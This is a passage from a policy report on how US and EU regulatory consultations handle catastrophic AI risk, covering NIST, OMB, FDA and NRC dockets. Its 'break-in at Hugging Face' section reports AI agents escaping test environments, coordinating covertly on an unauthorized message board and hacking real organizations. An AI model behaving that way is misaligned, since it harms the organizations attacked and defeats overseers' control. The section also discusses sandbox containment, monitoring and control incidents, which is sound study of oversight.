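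The opposing view is that treating loss of control as a security question keeps only the parts of the problem that resemble an attack by an outsider. Filters for hostile instructions don't help when there are none, and permissions don't help when the harmful act is permitted, as with the deleted emails. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes that operators oversee agents while they run, since access controls don't remove all the risk.

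Capable agents are also harder to contain. Security staff usually design a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software, on the assumption that most programs inside will not look for a way out. A misaligned agent might look for one, and might learn from what the monitors catch. The controls that protect the agent then also have to hold against it, and improve as fast as it does. The rapid gains in the British tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggest how hard that could be.

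### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, four months after the comment period closed, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. Both companies had submitted comments to NIST in March.

METR published the findings of its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

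CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small nonprofits, including METR, to investigate such events. Anthropic, Google and Meta said that their own models had also escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organizations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

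The incident supports the practical reading in one respect. Cybersecurity experts told CyberScoop that the companies' test environments had lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. Properly isolating the agents from one another would have prevented the message board, and the companies could have done that without a theory of machine motives.

METR's account counts more heavily against the priorities of the March docket. In it, the agents acted on their own motives, not on an outsider's hidden instructions, which most commenters ranked as the top threat. Identity records might have shown which agents took part but would not have stopped them. The Anthropic and TechNet filings describe an uncompromised agent that stays within its permissions, whereas these agents broke through theirs. NIST's January wording fits better because it covers uncompromised models that threaten a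 system's confidentiality or integrity.

Better isolation would also not explain why more than half of the agents joined in. Changing that behavior depends on how developers train models. The trade groups offered little on training beyond teaching models to refuse risky actions and ignore hostile instructions.

### What NIST has published since

NIST published its own account of the comments in May 2026, before the break-in. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents pose new security threats, that these threats slow adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

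Work on agent identity moved ahead quickly. By October, NIST's cybersecurity blog had published the second post in a series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

That same month, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) discussed uncompromised agents in more detail than most commenters had. NIST wrote this voluntary guide with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The guide uses the term "SI agents" because the government now prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to AI, and it defines them much as NIST had defined AI agents in January.

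The agencies define an "SI control incident" as significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break the policies or safeguards its operator set to limit the task or ensure human oversight. They consider an agent that obeys a prompt injection to be following the attacker's instructions, so they do not count the injection as the main cause of a control incident. This distinguishes two cases that the Frontier Model Forum had grouped together as "rogue action". The agencies also define a near miss, which the GovAI researchers had wanted NIST's misuse guidance to cover.

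The definition does not depend on the agent's goals, so an operator can apply it without settling any argument about them. It would probably cover two of Anthropic's examples, the calendar message and the salaries, if the consequences were significant. It might miss the deleted emails, where the agent was trying to follow the user's instructions.

On the survival scale, loss of control rose from a mention in January to a recommended practice in October. The agencies advise developers to:

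- limit communication between agents to intended channels
- watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights
- assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings
- prepare ways to shut an agent down quickly
- notify the government of incidents and share information publicly

The agencies tied this advice to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, as most commenters had wanted. They also compared their definition of a control incident with the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which Anthropic and Microsoft had criticized. They explained that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. This closely matches the two companies' request. But the agencies wrote the guide after a summer of escapes, which might have led them to write a similar one without any comments.

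According to CyberScoop, the agencies warned developers not to rely solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies do almost exactly that, because their tests produce more data than people can read.

The guide's ten headings cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting, and none concerns how developers train a model. In this sense the agencies accepted the framing of loss of control as a security question, but they restored the risk of losing control of agents that nobody has attacked.

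NIST's better-known reference works have been slower to change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), published in November, is a draft of the next edition of the taxonomy that Anthropic had said left out design flaws. It still sorts threats by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but a company that relies on it alone would find its categories a poor fit for what happened in July.

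## OMB's rules for federal agencies and the focus on particular uses

NIST can only advise developers, while OMB can give orders, though only to federal agencies. A concern that OMB includes in a memorandum can therefore become a binding duty for those agencies. OMB's memoranda on the government's own use of AI are use-based regulation, which attaches duties to particular uses of AI and not to the underlying model.

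Suppose three offices license the same language model. One uses it to summarize news articles, another uses it to review veterans' applications for benefits, and a third lets it adjust the pumps at a water plant. Under a use-based rule, the first office has almost no obligations, the second must protect applicants from unfair decisions, and the third must guard against a dangerous failure.

This scheme does not obviously cover a danger that comes from the model itself, such as an ability to coach a novice through making a nerve agent. The model has that ability in all three offices, but the water plant will test only whether it runs pumps safely, and the other two have even less reason to test its knowledge of chemistry.

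### How the 2024 memorandum worked

On November 1, 2023, OMB published a draft of *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, signed by its director, Shalanda Young (Young, 2023). It issued the final version, M-24-10, under the same title in March 2024 (Young, 2024). Both versions set up two categories of AI. Safety-impacting AI affects things like human life, the environment and critical infrastructure, and rights-impacting AI affects things like civil liberties, housing, jobs and access to public services.

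An agency applied M-24-10 in four steps:

1. It asked whether the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could significantly affect safety or rights. For safety, an output that directly produced an action also counted.
2. If the use was on one of OMB's two lists, the agency had to presume that the answer was yes. Only its Chief AI Officer could decide otherwise, after a documented risk assessment.
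3. It then had to follow minimum practices. These included an impact assessment, tests in realistic conditions, review by someone who had not built the system, monitoring, and human oversight. Rights-impacting uses also required checks for discrimination, notice to people who received an adverse decision, and a way to appeal.
4. If it could not comply, it had to stop using the AI. The Chief AI Officer could waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and OMB could grant one extension of up to a year.

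OMB rewrote the definitions between the draft and the final text, and again in April 2025, when it merged the two categories into one called "high-impact".

| | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI that could "meaningfully impact" safety | Output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect safety | High-impact: output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety |
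| Rights | Output is "a basis" for a decision with a significant effect | Output is "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or entity | Same definition as above |
| Presumed uses | 11 for safety, 11 for rights | 14 for safety, 14 for rights | 15 in one list |
| Minimum practices | 8, plus 6 for rights | 9, plus 6 for rights | 7 |
| Deadline | August 2024 | December 2024 | April 2026 |

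The change to the safety definition matters most for catastrophic risk. The draft did not tie safety-impacting AI to any decision, and it gave "biological or chemical harms" as an example of what such AI might cause. Still, it would have been hard to argue that a chatbot able to help a poisoner met this definition regardless of how an agency used it, because OMB had limited the whole draft to risks from the use of AI. The final wording ruled out that argument, since a chatbot used to summarize news produces no actions or decisions.

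### What commenters asked for

OMB received 208 comments and answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (OMB, 2024). It grouped the comments by subject and did not name who made each request.

| Request | What OMB did |
|---|---|
| Narrow the definitions, which could catch harmless uses | Adjusted the wording |
| Replace the definitions with a closed list of consequential decisions | Refused, because no list could cover every federal mission |
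| Sort uses into risk tiers, as in the EU's AI Act | Refused, calling its own method more streamlined |
| Ban some uses, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing | Refused |
| Restrict waivers or make them public | Required yearly certification and a public summary of each waiver |
| Stop asking for details of vendors' training data | Kept the requirement, but pointed out that agencies could accept a description |
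| Allow more time | Moved the deadline back four months |
| Cover national security systems | Refused, citing Executive Order 14110 |

Several of these requests would have helped companies that sell to the government, and the trade associations TechNet (2023), SIIA (2023) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) filed letters. But OMB's reply does not show which of them, if any, persuaded it to narrow the definitions.

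Civil society groups had mixed results. Conner (2023), writing for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the draft's definitions "thoughtful", but OMB then narrowed them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked OMB to end the blanket exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) wanted officials to read the national security exemptions narrowly and to cut back passages promoting AI adoption. OMB kept the exemptions and called promoting innovation a core objective.

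The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023) wanted each agency's public inventory of AI uses to show waivers and include impact assessments. OMB required agencies to publish summaries of their waivers, but it did not require them to publish the assessments.

### Hardly anyone raised catastrophic risk

OMB's reply has 27 headings, on subjects from the qualifications of Chief AI Officers to the environment. None is about chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks carried out with AI, or loss of control. Some commenters worried about "dual-use systems", but they meant systems that serve both national security and ordinary purposes. Others feared that published lists of AI uses would help attackers.

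OMB's reply is a summary, so it could have left out a single paragraph about bioweapons in one letter. But several of its answers each address a point that only one commenter made, such as a doubt about OMB's legal authority to make agencies stop using AI. OMB would probably have answered a developed argument about catastrophe too.

This silence is weak evidence of what companies thought about the risk. OMB had asked about agencies' own use of AI, and Executive Order 14110 had assigned the testing of powerful models to the Commerce Department. People who worried about the models themselves had good reason to save their arguments for NIST and NTIA.

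In deciding whether to add a use to its lists, OMB considered whether a federal agency was likely to do it and whether it was "sufficiently discrete and concrete" for safeguards to work. Both considerations would have weighed against adding a model's general ability to help with weapons, which is neither an agency activity nor a discrete use.

OMB's draft and both later versions listed outputs that "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions" as a source of risk. This resembles the language about weapons in Biden's order, but OMB attached no requirement to it.

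The other place was OMB's advice on buying generative AI, which singled out dual-use foundation models in both the draft and M-24-10. The draft encouraged agencies to write "external AI red teaming" into contracts. M-24-10 encouraged them to require test results, but the tests could be internal or external, so a seller could submit results from its own. The risks OMB named were discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe or deceptive outputs. Outputs that give advice on weapons could count as "unsafe", but OMB didn't mention them.

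OMB does not explain in its reply why it stopped insisting on outside testers. It does say that, in response to some commenters' questions about the environmental impact of training large models, it added advice that agencies consider the carbon emissions of services that rely on dual-use foundation models. On this evidence, the comments led OMB to write more about these models' emissions than about their misuse.

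### The 2025 replacements

On April 3, 2025, Young's successor, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). President Trump had ordered the revision in January, so the 2023 comments are not needed to explain it.

Vought kept the basic structure. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and keep humans in charge, or stop using it. The grounds for a waiver are the same. Merging the categories extended some protections, because the requirements for public feedback and a chance to appeal had covered only rights-impacting uses and now also cover safety-impacting uses where appropriate.

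Other requirements got weaker. Vought dropped the separate duties to notify people of adverse decisions and to let them opt out of AI. Some commenters had called the notice requirements too burdensome in 2023, but OMB kept them at the time. Pilot programs of limited size and length are now exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply those practices where practicable. An appropriate official can now decide that a listed use is not high-impact by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing, a decision only the Chief AI Officer could make in 2024. OMB also removed the term "dual-use foundation models" and its advice on testing them.

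OMB also revised its rules on buying AI. It asked the public for input on procurement the day it issued M-24-10, according to Mondaq's *OMB Issues Memo to Guide Agency Use of AI*. That September it issued M-24-18, which dealt with cooperation within and between agencies, managing AI's risks and performance, and keeping the market competitive, according to the Digital Government Hub's summary. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, replaced it (Vought, 2025).

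Under M-25-22, assessing a system's risk still starts with how the agency will use it. Buyers must identify the system's foreseeable uses and, as far as practicable, judge whether any is likely to be high-impact. The rules don't cover common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, or AI that a contractor uses without being told to.

OMB has since set terms for models themselves on one subject, "woke AI." Its December 2025 memorandum M-26-04 carries out President Trump's order against it and covers the language models that agencies buy, whichever office will use them. Memoranda M-26-09 to M-26-15 on the White House list, which run to late June 2026, have titles on other subjects, such as encryption and computer logs.

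Across M-24-10 and M-25-21, the four catastrophic concerns fared very differently.

| Concern | Treatment in M-24-10 and M-25-21 | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of critical systems | Minimum practices for AI that runs infrastructure, vehicles or medical devices | Binding duty |
| CBRN misuse | The phrase about lowering the barrier to harmful actions; in 2024 also advice to test for "unsafe" outputs | Mention only |
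| Large-scale cyberattack | The same general phrase, with no reference to AI-run attacks | Mention only, at most |
| Loss of control | Human oversight and fail-safes for high-stakes uses | Absent as a concern, though these safeguards would help |

Even the binding duty has an exception for research. Both memoranda list the design and development of hazardous biological agents as a covered use, but they exclude AI that agencies use for basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to produce an AI application. A government scientist who uses a model to study a dangerous virus may therefore not have to follow any of the minimum practices.

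### Who answers for the model

The argument for OMB's approach is that duties should fall on whoever knows how a system will be used. The agency, unlike the developer, can tell whether a summarizer will handle news or veterans' claims. It can also test the system on its own cases, weigh the benefit, train its staff and switch the system off. OMB gave this reasoning when commenters asked it to run the new requirements through FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for the whole government. It replied that a summarizer needs different testing for news than for benefit claims, so one central approval could not cover both.

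The argument for focusing on particular uses is strong for failures of critical systems. An AI system that misreads a sensor may be harmless in an office but deadly at a dam, and the dam's operators can install a fail-safe. OMB also had a legal reason for this focus, since Congress had told it to write rules for agencies, not developers.

The objection is that no office is responsible for the model as a whole. Suppose forty offices use one model for forty minor tasks. None of the tasks is high-impact, so these rules don't require any office to test the model, and the government can come to depend on it without anyone having asked whether it would help build a weapon or deceive its operators. If one task is high-impact, the office responsible for it tests the model's performance on that task, but may not be able to examine the model itself. OMB told agencies without access to the code, model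 or data to query the service and observe its outputs, or to send test data to the vendor and get the results back.

Classifying AI by its use works especially badly for loss of control, because an agent that escapes its operators is no longer doing the task that determined its category. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test. OMB's rules didn't apply to OpenAI, but a similar scheme would have classified those agents by the purpose of the test. M-24-10 also exempted AI that an agency was running only in controlled tests to meet the memo's requirements.

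In 2024 OMB's defenders had a good answer to this objection, that the Commerce Department handled the models while OMB dealt with uses. Developers' duty to report safety tests ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, and the government review that began in 2026 is voluntary. Agencies still have binding duties for their uses of AI, but no federal rule that replaced the order requires developers to test the underlying models.

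OMB could close part of that gap without regulating developers by requiring agencies to ask for the results of weapons and deception tests before they buy a highly capable model, much as it now sets terms about political bias. Sellers could object that agencies rarely have the staff to interpret such results, and that a small office buying a summarizer should not have to try. A single federal tester, such as CAISI, could do that work once for every agency. This would resemble the central approval that OMB rejected for uses, but the case for it is much better here because a model's knowledge of nerve agents is the same in every office.

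## How comments to the FDA and the NRC treat AI risk

Unlike OMB, which had to invent categories for high-stakes AI, the FDA and the NRC were judging dangerous products long before they dealt with AI. Both have tried to fit AI into their existing procedures. A concern about AI does best at these agencies when it can be restated as a harm they already guard against, such as an unsafe drug or a damaged reactor.

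### How the FDA calculates model risk

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under its seven steps, a company defines the question the model will help answer, describes the model's exact role (its "context of use"), and rates the model's risk. The company then plans how to show that the output can be trusted, carries out the plan, records the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

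The risk rating has two parts. Model influence is how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA adapted the idea from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

In the FDA's main example, Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in a clinic for 24 hours after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants by their baseline characteristics and lab results, and then send them home.

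- Influence is high, because nothing except the model decides who goes home.
- Consequence is high, because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.
- Model risk is therefore high, and the FDA may ask for everything on its list of evidence, from training data to error rates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people in the trial would have the reaction and the model wrongly clears one in ten of them, so two people go home in danger. Adding a blood test that catches nine out of ten of the model's mistakes would reduce the expected number to 0.2. The FDA allows this in its last step, where a company can lower a model's influence by adding other evidence. The consequence rating stays high because the FDA assesses it without regard to how the company uses the model.

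The FDA's second example works like the improved version of the first. A camera system checks whether vials of Drug B contain the right volume, and staff also measure a sample from every batch.

| Case | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, model alone | High | High | High |
| Drug A, model plus blood test (invented) | Low | High | Medium |
| Drug B, camera plus sampling | Low | High | Medium |

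The method suits decisions about one drug, but it cannot separate grave harms from catastrophic ones. One possible death in a trial already gets the top rating for consequence, so a mistake that could kill a million people would rate no higher. Adding a second source of evidence would lower the overall risk rating to medium in either case. Under the Hand formula, by contrast, a larger loss always counts for more. FDA reviewers could demand more than the rating suggests, and a drug trial limits how many people one mistake can affect.

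The FDA also defined model risk as the chance of a bad decision and "not risk intrinsic to the model". This is a very pure form of use-based regulation. Under this definition, a model able to design a toxin would rate low if a company used it only to sort routine paperwork. In practice, the FDA would not rate that use at all, because the guidance excludes internal operations. It also excludes drug discovery, the early search for promising molecules, and a footnote excludes cybersecurity, though the FDA said companies should consider it.

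The FDA took its definitions of AI and machine learning from Executive Order 14110. It did not use the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which mentions biological weapons.

### What drug and technology companies asked for

The FDA said in its Federal Register notice that the draft framework was informed by more than 800 comments on two 2023 discussion papers and by over 300 drug submissions that used AI. It asked commenters to focus on how well the framework matched industry's experience and whether companies had enough ways to consult the agency.

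Companies and their trade associations submitted most of the comments to the FDA. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug & Biological Product Development* (2025), from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, includes slides from a workshop the initiative ran in October 2025, where FDA official Gabriel Innes presented a tally of commenters. Of the 98 commenters, 54 were regulated companies or their trade associations and 11 were technology companies. Only two were private individuals, whereas thousands of individuals wrote to the White House about copyright.

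Innes's staff split the letters into 1,455 comments. Nearly half were general, 472 concerned the risk framework, 73 concerned maintaining models over time, and 54 concerned scope. The slides listed clarity, data quality, model evaluation, documentation and meetings with the FDA as themes. The list includes no catastrophic concerns, although Innes labelled it non-exhaustive.

The main industry groups accepted the FDA's framework and tried to keep its scope narrow. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports the positions of PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, and BIO, which represents biotechnology firms. PhRMA agreed that the guidance should exclude models that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. It also asked the FDA to state that the agency has no regulatory authority over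 such models. That is a much larger request, because the FDA can widen the scope of its next guidance, but would find it awkward to claim authority it had said it lacked.

BIO asked the FDA to exempt models with little or no risk from submitting the credibility plan and report. It also supported leaving out drug discovery. In 2023 BIO had wanted clarity on AI from the first search for a drug target to monitoring after sale, and the explicit exclusion provided some of that clarity.

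Other commenters asked for a clearer explanation of risk. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy noted that the FDA's definition concerns bad regulatory decisions while its examples concern injured patients, and asked which kind of risk companies should assess. Of the reported comments, this one came closest to questioning what the FDA meant by risk, but it still considered only risks within the life of a single drug.

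Generative models, which produce text or images and can serve many purposes, fit the framework badly. The Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit that works on drug development methods, asked how the FDA would evaluate them. BIO noted that companies often rent a model from a vendor and can't inspect how it works. It wanted the FDA to find a way to get the information the agency needs while protecting the vendor's secrets.

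The Consumer Technology Association, whose members include developers of general-purpose language models, asked the FDA to confirm that these developers would not have to follow its quality-system rules for device makers, even if a device used their model (CTA, 2025). It wanted the FDA to focus more on how the finished product performs and less on training data, which a cloud provider may not have.

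CTA's request is sensible for a device that reads X-rays. A hospital cares whether the device finds the tumour, and a list of the billions of web pages in the training data would tell it little. The drawback is that each manufacturer checks one task and nobody at the FDA examines the underlying model. If fifty devices used the same faulty model, the fault could appear in all of them before anyone connected the cases. The request would leave the FDA in much the same position as OMB, whose rules make each office responsible for its own use of AI.

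### AI-enabled devices and changes after approval

The FDA's parallel draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers AI inside medical devices. According to an FDA bulletin, it recommends what a manufacturer should include in an application to sell such a device and how to manage the device throughout its life, from design to maintenance. It drew 46 comments.

Device makers objected more strongly than drug companies had. *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that the two main associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), wanted the guidance comprehensively revised. Both asked the FDA to limit it to deep learning, meaning large neural networks, and to leave simpler methods such as decision trees under its existing software guidance. MDMA also wanted the cybersecurity section removed because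 the FDA already has separate guidance on it.

AdvaMed warned against a "one-size-fits-all approach". That phrase is a little unfair to the draft, because the FDA had said it meant to match its expectations to a device's risk, as even the makers of over-the-counter products acknowledged in their letter. AdvaMed's narrower request is reasonable, though it sorts devices by technique rather than risk, and even a decision tree can kill a patient if it sets insulin doses.

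The American College of Radiology complained that the FDA's draft encouraged manufacturers to monitor devices after sale but did not require it, and that it did not specify methods such as outside audits. The American Medical Association largely praised the draft and urged the FDA to finish it.

Changes after approval matter more for AI than for most devices, because a model can perform worse on patients who differ from the people in its training data, and because manufacturers often want to retrain it. CHPA (2025), the association for over-the-counter medicines and devices, asked the FDA to apply the guidance only to new applications. It accepted that a change to the algorithm should trigger the new paperwork, but argued that an unrelated change, such as a security update, should not.

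The FDA has settled part of this question in its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them, and can then make those updates without a new application each time. The FDA issued guidance on these plans in December 2024 and, after public input, a final version in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

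In the drug draft, the FDA also discussed "self-evolving" models, which adapt without human intervention. It told manufacturers to keep measuring such a model's performance, decide in advance what would trigger a retest, and report changes that affect performance. BIO welcomed the FDA's openness to these models.

This is the closest either group came to discussing loss of control, though the resemblance is weak. The FDA was thinking of a model used in a factory whose accuracy drifts as it takes in new data, and gave no sign of worrying that a model might hide its errors from the people measuring them. Regular checks would help with both problems, but a model that behaves well only during checks would pass them.

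### Where the FDA's drafts stand in 2026

Neither draft was final as of the latest available evidence. A March 2026 copy of the FDA's web page still marked the drug guidance "not for implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes the device guidance, but on the B-list, which holds the device centre's lower priorities. It is therefore not yet possible to compare the draft and final text of either guidance, which would be the best test of whose comments mattered.

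The FDA has started to treat generative models separately. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals, describes a "competency-based approach" to devices that use generative AI. The agency sought comments on this approach in 2026. CTA and others had asked for clearer treatment of these models, though the FDA was already holding advisory meetings on the subject in November 2024.

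Several people behind the FDA's AI policy have left, including the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in July in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, who had been the FDA's listed main contact for the drug draft and now works in industry, said it was unclear who was leading the agency-wide effort. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects further changes for devices. Its *AI as health care* notes that the FDA has signalled that it intends to streamline its guidance on software and AI, and that new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance are still to come.

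The FDA has adopted the government's new term "super intelligence" (FDA, 2026), but the term covers the same tumour detectors and trial-planning tools as before. The agency's current pages can therefore mislead anyone searching for catastrophic risk.

### The NRC's plan and its levels of autonomy

The worst outcome the NRC deals with, a reactor accident that spreads radiation over a wide area, is clearly a catastrophe, and the agency already takes it seriously. The open question is whether its existing rules still prevent such an accident when AI helps run the plant.

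The NRC took comments on a draft AI strategic plan in July and August 2022 and published the final plan in 2023. The plan's goals were for the agency to get ready to review AI, organize that work, train staff, work with partners and try out AI internally. It proposed no duties for plants. The part most relevant to safety is a scale of autonomy, which the NRC called notional.

| Level | Who decides | Illustration |
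|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Operators use conventional instruments |
| 1, insight | People, with help from a machine | A tool finds old maintenance records |
| 2, collaboration | People, who check the machine's recommendations | A model suggests a pump setting and an operator approves it |
| 3, operation | The machine, with people supervising | A model adjusts the pump and an operator can step in |
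| 4, fully autonomous | The machine, with no human intervention | A small remote reactor runs itself |

The illustrations are invented. The NRC wrote that higher levels may need closer scrutiny, since people have less chance to catch a mistake.

The scale measures how much authority people give an AI system, on the assumption that the system will not seek more. Level 4 therefore does not mean loss of control. An autonomous reactor that does what its designers intended is under control in the sense that matters here, even if nobody is in the control room. An AI system at Level 2 could be out of control if it misled the operator who approves its suggestions.

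Under the rules for existing large reactors, only licensed people may work the controls, so Level 4 would need an exemption or different rules. The NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit contractor, to look for other places where existing regulation does not suit AI. The institute reviewed the agency's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the rules. Its 2024 study found gaps in a minority of them, including some written on the unstated assumption that a person will carry out an action.

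### Relying on the existing safety analysis

Every US nuclear plant has a safety analysis, a study of the accidents the plant must withstand. An owner can change equipment without the NRC's prior approval if the change passes a list of tests. For example, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident already in the analysis, or make a new type of accident possible. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote guidance on applying these tests to digital equipment, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020, before the AI plan existed.

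The case for using the same route for AI is strong where a separate protection system can shut the reactor down. If a model mishandles a pump, the result is a pump failure, which the analysis already covers, and the shutdown system works whether the fault came from a model, a valve or an operator. This makes it possible to know the worst the model can do without understanding its reasoning.

That argument depends on keeping the model away from the protection system. Plants get much of their safety from duplicate equipment, which only helps if the duplicates fail separately. As a simplified example, suppose a reactor has four shutdown channels, any one of which is enough, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in a trillion demands. If all four run the same model, and it misreads the same unusual condition in every channel, they may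 fail together as often as one does, once in 1,000 demands. The NRC worried about these "common-cause failures" in ordinary software for decades, and a learned model makes them harder to rule out because nobody can list the conditions it will misread.

AI could also damage a plant's safety analysis without touching the plant. Some companies want to use generative AI to draft licensing documents, which the AI Now Institute has criticized. A drafting tool would rank near the bottom of the NRC's autonomy scale because it controls nothing, but its errors could end up in the analysis that every later judgment relies on. The FDA's drug guidance has the same gap, because it excludes the drafting of regulatory submissions as an operational matter. FDA reviewers also use an AI tool called Elsa to summarize what companies send. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (Eglovitch, 2025) quotes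 a lawyer who described agency feedback that made so little sense that the reviewer might not have written it.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The new rules must set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and be final within 18 months. The order's opening describes AI as an energy-intensive industry that new reactors could power. AI companies therefore have an interest in faster reactor licensing that is separate from whether AI is safe in a control room, and readers of their comments to the NRC should distinguish the two subjects.

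### What a silent docket can show

Catastrophic concerns are scarce in these proceedings, and unevenly so.

| Concern | FDA drafts | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Absent | Absent from the AI plan |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Mention only for drugs; for devices, advice on protecting the device itself | Binding security rules for plants, not specific to AI |
| Loss of control | Absent, though advice on monitoring self-evolving models would help | Absent; the autonomy scale covers authority people choose to give |
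| Failure of critical systems | Recommended practice, at the scale of patients | Binding duty, through rules written before AI |

The emptiest row is also the most surprising, because drug companies know more than almost anyone about biological and chemical hazards. Many use biological design tools, models that propose new proteins or other molecules. In 2022, drug discovery researchers Fabio Urbina and colleagues described reversing a model that normally steers away from toxic compounds. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of these molecules, and making one would have been the hard part for most attackers, but the model had needed only a small change.

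The FDA is silent about such tools mostly because they fall outside its jurisdiction. Companies apply to the FDA to test or sell drugs, which someone designing a weapon would not do. Fakhouri told a conference in December 2025 that using AI for discovery, such as predicting how a protein folds, is out of scope, and Innes's slides allow an exception only "in very specific situations". A comment about nerve agents would have been better directed to NIST's misuse guidance than to this docket. The January 2025 draft of that guidance includes the design of new agents among its sample scenarios.

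An agency's questions also affect which risks commenters discuss, but less than they seem to. In 2025 the FDA stressed two narrow questions, but in 2023 it had asked a much more open one, about where in drug development companies most needed regulatory clarity about AI. BIO (2023) answered with eight subjects, including laboratory studies, trial design, safety monitoring after sale and device rules. The risks it discussed elsewhere in its letter were biased data, poor data quality and "black box" models that even their designers can't explain. It did not bring up misuse, probably because it already understood that misuse was outside the FDA's remit.

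BIO endorsed the boundary that keeps design tools out of the FDA's guidance, and PhRMA wanted part of it made firmer. Their likely motive was to avoid paperwork for early research, most of which fails before any patient is involved, and endorsing the boundary is not the same as denying that design tools are dangerous. But a company that tells the FDA the subject belongs elsewhere, and then says nothing when NIST asks about it, has chosen not to discuss it. That choice is visible only when the two dockets are read together.

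Because an agency's remit affects which risks commenters raise, it is useful to compare one organization's letters to different agencies. If a trade association discusses weapons with NIST but only paperwork with the FDA, it is fitting its comments to each agency's remit. If it mentions weapons to neither, the remits don't explain its silence. Comparing different organizations in the same docket is much less informative, because nearly everyone who writes to the FDA about drug applications does so for the same reason.

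The NRC's silence about loss of control is harder to explain by jurisdiction, since a misbehaving controller in a reactor would plainly be the agency's business. A better explanation is that the 2022 plan set goals for the agency's own staff and contained no rule about controllers, at a time when no plant was proposing to let AI run a reactor. A later proposal to let a model operate safety equipment would be a fairer test, because commenters who didn't mention deceptive or unpredictable models could no longer say that the question hadn't come up.

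## The consultations on the EU AI Act

A comment about nerve agents would have fit the European Commission's consultations on AI, though not the FDA's docket, because the Commission was preparing a law for every sector except the military and asked broad questions about what could go wrong. The draft Act did not address catastrophic risk, but the final Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to those models. No other proceeding covered here added a binding duty on catastrophic risk that was absent from the draft. Legislators added these rules in 2022 and 2023, after the two main consultations had closed.

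### The White Paper of 2020

The first consultation was about a White Paper, a document in which the European Commission sets out options before it proposes a law. According to the Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) page, the consultation ran from February 19 to June 14, 2020, and covered support for AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. The Commission suggested binding requirements mainly for "high-risk" AI. To count as high-risk, AI had to be used in a sector where serious harm was likely, such as healthcare or energy, and the particular use also had to be risky.

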